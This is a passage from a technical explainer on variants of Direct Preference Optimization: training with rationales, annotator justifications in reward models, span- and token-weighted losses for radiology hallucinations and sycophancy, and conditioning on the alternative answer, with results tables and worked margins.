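In the main experiments, the model being trained, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, also wrote the rationales. Just and colleagues used up to 12,000 pairs from each of two datasets, Orca and UltraFeedback. GPT-4o judged the trained models' answers to 512 test prompts. On Orca, the DPO model's win rate against the supervised model levelled off at about 60% after 9,000 pairs. The model trained with rationales reached that rate after 3,000 pairs and later passed 66%. On both datasets, training with rationales also produced a model that won more than 60% of direct comparisons with the DPO model.

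The answers changed in other ways too. TriviaQA, in the table, is a test of factual recall.

| Training | Average answer length, Orca | Average answer length, UltraFeedback | TriviaQA accuracy, Orca | TriviaQA accuracy, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 2,021 | 2,066 | 34.9% | 31.5% |
| DPO with rationales | 364 | 1,299 | 35.7% | 33.1% |

Just and colleagues observe that answers on Orca become much shorter when the rationales mention conciseness. The gains on TriviaQA are small by comparison.

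Their theoretical argument for this efficiency is weaker than the experiments. It sets an upper limit on the generalisation error, the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on new data. The limit is tighter for training with rationales if the label $L$ nearly determines the rationale $z$, meaning that the conditional entropy $H(z \mid L)$ is small. But a label with two possible values carries at most 0.693 nats, so under this condition the rationale can carry little more than that. The theorem therefore covers explanations that do little more than repeat the verdict, but not an explanation such as "the notice gives 6 pm for Friday", which contains far more information.

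### Does learning to explain change the answers?

The rationale term contains the probability of the explanation, not of either answer. It can affect the model's answers only because the model uses the same parameters to produce explanations and answers. After training, the model answers without writing an explanation first.

Two experiments with bad rationales indicate that the benefit of rationales is real. In one, Just and colleagues shuffled the rationales among the pairs, and the resulting model won less than 1% of comparisons with the model trained on the original rationales. Extra text alone therefore doesn't produce the benefit. But such a low win rate suggests that the irrelevant text damaged the model generally, so we can learn little from the experiment about how good explanations help.

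The second experiment is more informative because it reverses the meaning of the rationales while keeping them as fluent and nearly as relevant as the originals. The model trained on the reversed rationales lost 87% of comparisons and won 10%, so the content of the explanations evidently carries over to the answers.

It is less clear whether the model learns to connect an answer to its prompt. Just and colleagues compared general rationales with detailed ones that refer to specific points in the prompt and the answers. The model reached a high win rate sooner with the general rationales, which they suggest is probably because the same qualities recur across many pairs. They give clarity, conciseness and directness as examples, and a reader can mostly judge these without seeing the prompt. The rationales that worked faster were therefore closer to a response-only reward, although both kinds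 beat plain DPO.

A generated rationale is also a guess, because the model that writes it is given the annotator's choice but not the reason for it. If an annotator rejected "It closes at 8 pm" for being curt, the model's rationale may instead be that the answer contradicts the notice. The invented reason is better here, but if a pair were mislabelled, the model would have to justify the wrong choice.

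The rationale term, weighted by $\gamma$, pushes with constant strength, like the likelihood term that some developers add to DPO. At $\beta = 0.1$, any $\gamma$ above 0.05 makes this term stronger than DPO's push on each answer from the start of training.

### Reasons written by the annotators

For *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) asked the annotators themselves to explain their preferences. Three to five people judged most pairs, and each recorded how much better one answer was and why. The NVIDIA team then removed pairs on which the annotators disagreed too much, leaving 7,118.

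They used these data to train several reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. One kind read both answers, wrote a justification and then gave a verdict. Others produced only a verdict sentence, or only the number of the better answer. An ordinary Bradley–Terry model scored each answer separately. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench, where the Chat-Hard category compares good answers with slightly better ones.

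| What the model learned to produce | Overall | Chat-Hard | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Justification and verdict | 88.1 | 82.2 | 90.9 | 84.9 |
| Verdict sentence | 88.4 | 78.7 | 93.4 | 85.3 |
| Number of the better answer | 90.0 | 80.0 | 93.1 | 90.9 |
| Bradley–Terry score | 91.5 | 80.3 | 90.5 | 97.9 |

Overall, the model did better without the reasons. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model may learn why one answer is better more effectively on its own than from people's explanations. They caution that the dataset is small and that annotators wrote their explanations in free form, so other data could lead to a different conclusion.

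Results by category were more mixed. On Chat-Hard, which resembles the training data most closely, justifications raised accuracy by 2.2 points over the number alone. They lowered it by 6.0 points on reasoning, which covers mathematics and code, where the annotators' general remarks offer little guidance. Varied justifications also helped. With one per pair instead of up to three, the Chat-Hard score was only 71.7.

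Annotators' ratings of how strongly they preferred an answer, from 1 to 3, were simpler and easier to use, though they don't include the reason for the preference. Multiplying the Bradley–Terry loss for each pair by this rating raised the overall score from 91.5 to 92.7.

These results don't contradict those of Just and colleagues. A justifying reward model writes an explanation first and bases its choice on it, so a poor explanation can lead to the wrong choice. In rationale-enriched DPO, the model learns to write explanations as a side task during training and doesn't write them when it answers.

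### Marking the lines that matter

Sometimes the reason for a preference applies to one part of an answer, and a developer can mark that part. *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation* (Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) is about a model that describes chest X-rays. Radiologists often compare an image with an earlier one, so a model trained on their reports learns to write that the heart size "is unchanged" even when it has no earlier image to compare with.

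GPT-4 went through about 20,000 real reports line by line. It kept the lines that didn't mention an earlier exam, deleted those that made no sense without one, and rewrote the rest. "Consolidation has worsened", for example, became "Consolidation is present". The edited report served as the chosen answer and the original as the rejected one. The method then replaces each log-probability in the DPO loss with a weighted sum over the parts of the report:

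$$f(\pi,y,x) = \sum_i w_i\,\log\pi(y_i \mid x,\,y_{<i}), \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if part } i \text{ was deleted or rewritten}\\ \gamma & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the weight on unaffected text. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\gamma = 0$ removes from the loss every line the two reports share.

Shared lines after the first difference generally don't cancel in ordinary DPO, because they follow different text in each report. Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a rewritten line by 1, lowered that of the original line by 2, and lowered that of the correct lines after it in the rejected report by a total of 4. At $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is 0.7 with $\gamma = 1$, and more than half of it comes from making correct lines less likely. With $\gamma = 0$, the margin is 0.3 and comes only from the original line and its rewrite.

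Banerjee and colleagues report that DPO reduced the number of lines mentioning invented earlier exams by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8, while measures of clinical accuracy held steady. Their experiments included the ordinary DPO loss, so the edited pairs seem to account for much of the improvement, regardless of how much the weights add. The reduction is more impressive because GPT-4 had removed only about 60% of the references to earlier exams from the training reports.

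The marks show the model which words are wrong, but not that they are wrong because the earlier image is missing. In every pair, the chosen report has fewer references to earlier exams, so the model can fit the data by avoiding words such as "unchanged" whatever the input contains. This does no harm if the system never receives an earlier image, but a system that sometimes receives one would also need pairs in which a comparison with that image is correct.

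TD-DPO (July 2026) applies the weighting to single tokens to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. It trains on pairs of near-identical clinical answers, and its loss gives more weight to the tokens that differ. For "It closes at 6 pm" and "It closes at 8 pm", the digit would get more weight than the "pm" that follows. Contrastive revisions serve the same goal by editing the answers instead of the loss.

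Whether an answer is sycophantic also depends on the prompt, since agreeing is correct when the user is right. Token weights can't express that condition. If the user is wrong in every training pair, the model learns from the differing tokens to disagree, just as one model trained with DPO on false hints alone came to avoid correct hints too. As with prompt contrasts, the data must also include pairs where the user is right and the chosen answer agrees.

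### Letting the policy see the other answer

In ordinary DPO, the policy assigns a probability to each answer without seeing the other one. InSPO (December 2025) lets it condition on the alternative during training. Applied to the DPO margin, the idea gives

$$m = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x,\,y_l)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x,\,y_l)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x,\,y_w)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x,\,y_w)}$$

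The implicit reward of an answer can now depend on the answer it is compared with. "It closes at 8 pm" might score well against "I don't know" and badly against "It closes at 6 pm on Friday", because the direct contradiction leads the policy to attend to the notice again.

This also removes the Bradley–Terry model's requirement that the margins for answer A over B, B over C and C over A sum to zero. If 73% of people prefer the first answer in each of these pairs, a policy that sees both answers can give every pair a margin of 1.

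But the comparison adds no new facts about the annotator, because the dataset still holds the same input, two answers and label. When every chosen answer is both more accurate and longer, giving the policy the alternative lets it measure both differences but doesn't reveal which one decided the label. Users' questions also normally come without a second answer, so whatever the policy learns from comparing answers has to carry over to prompts with nothing to compare.
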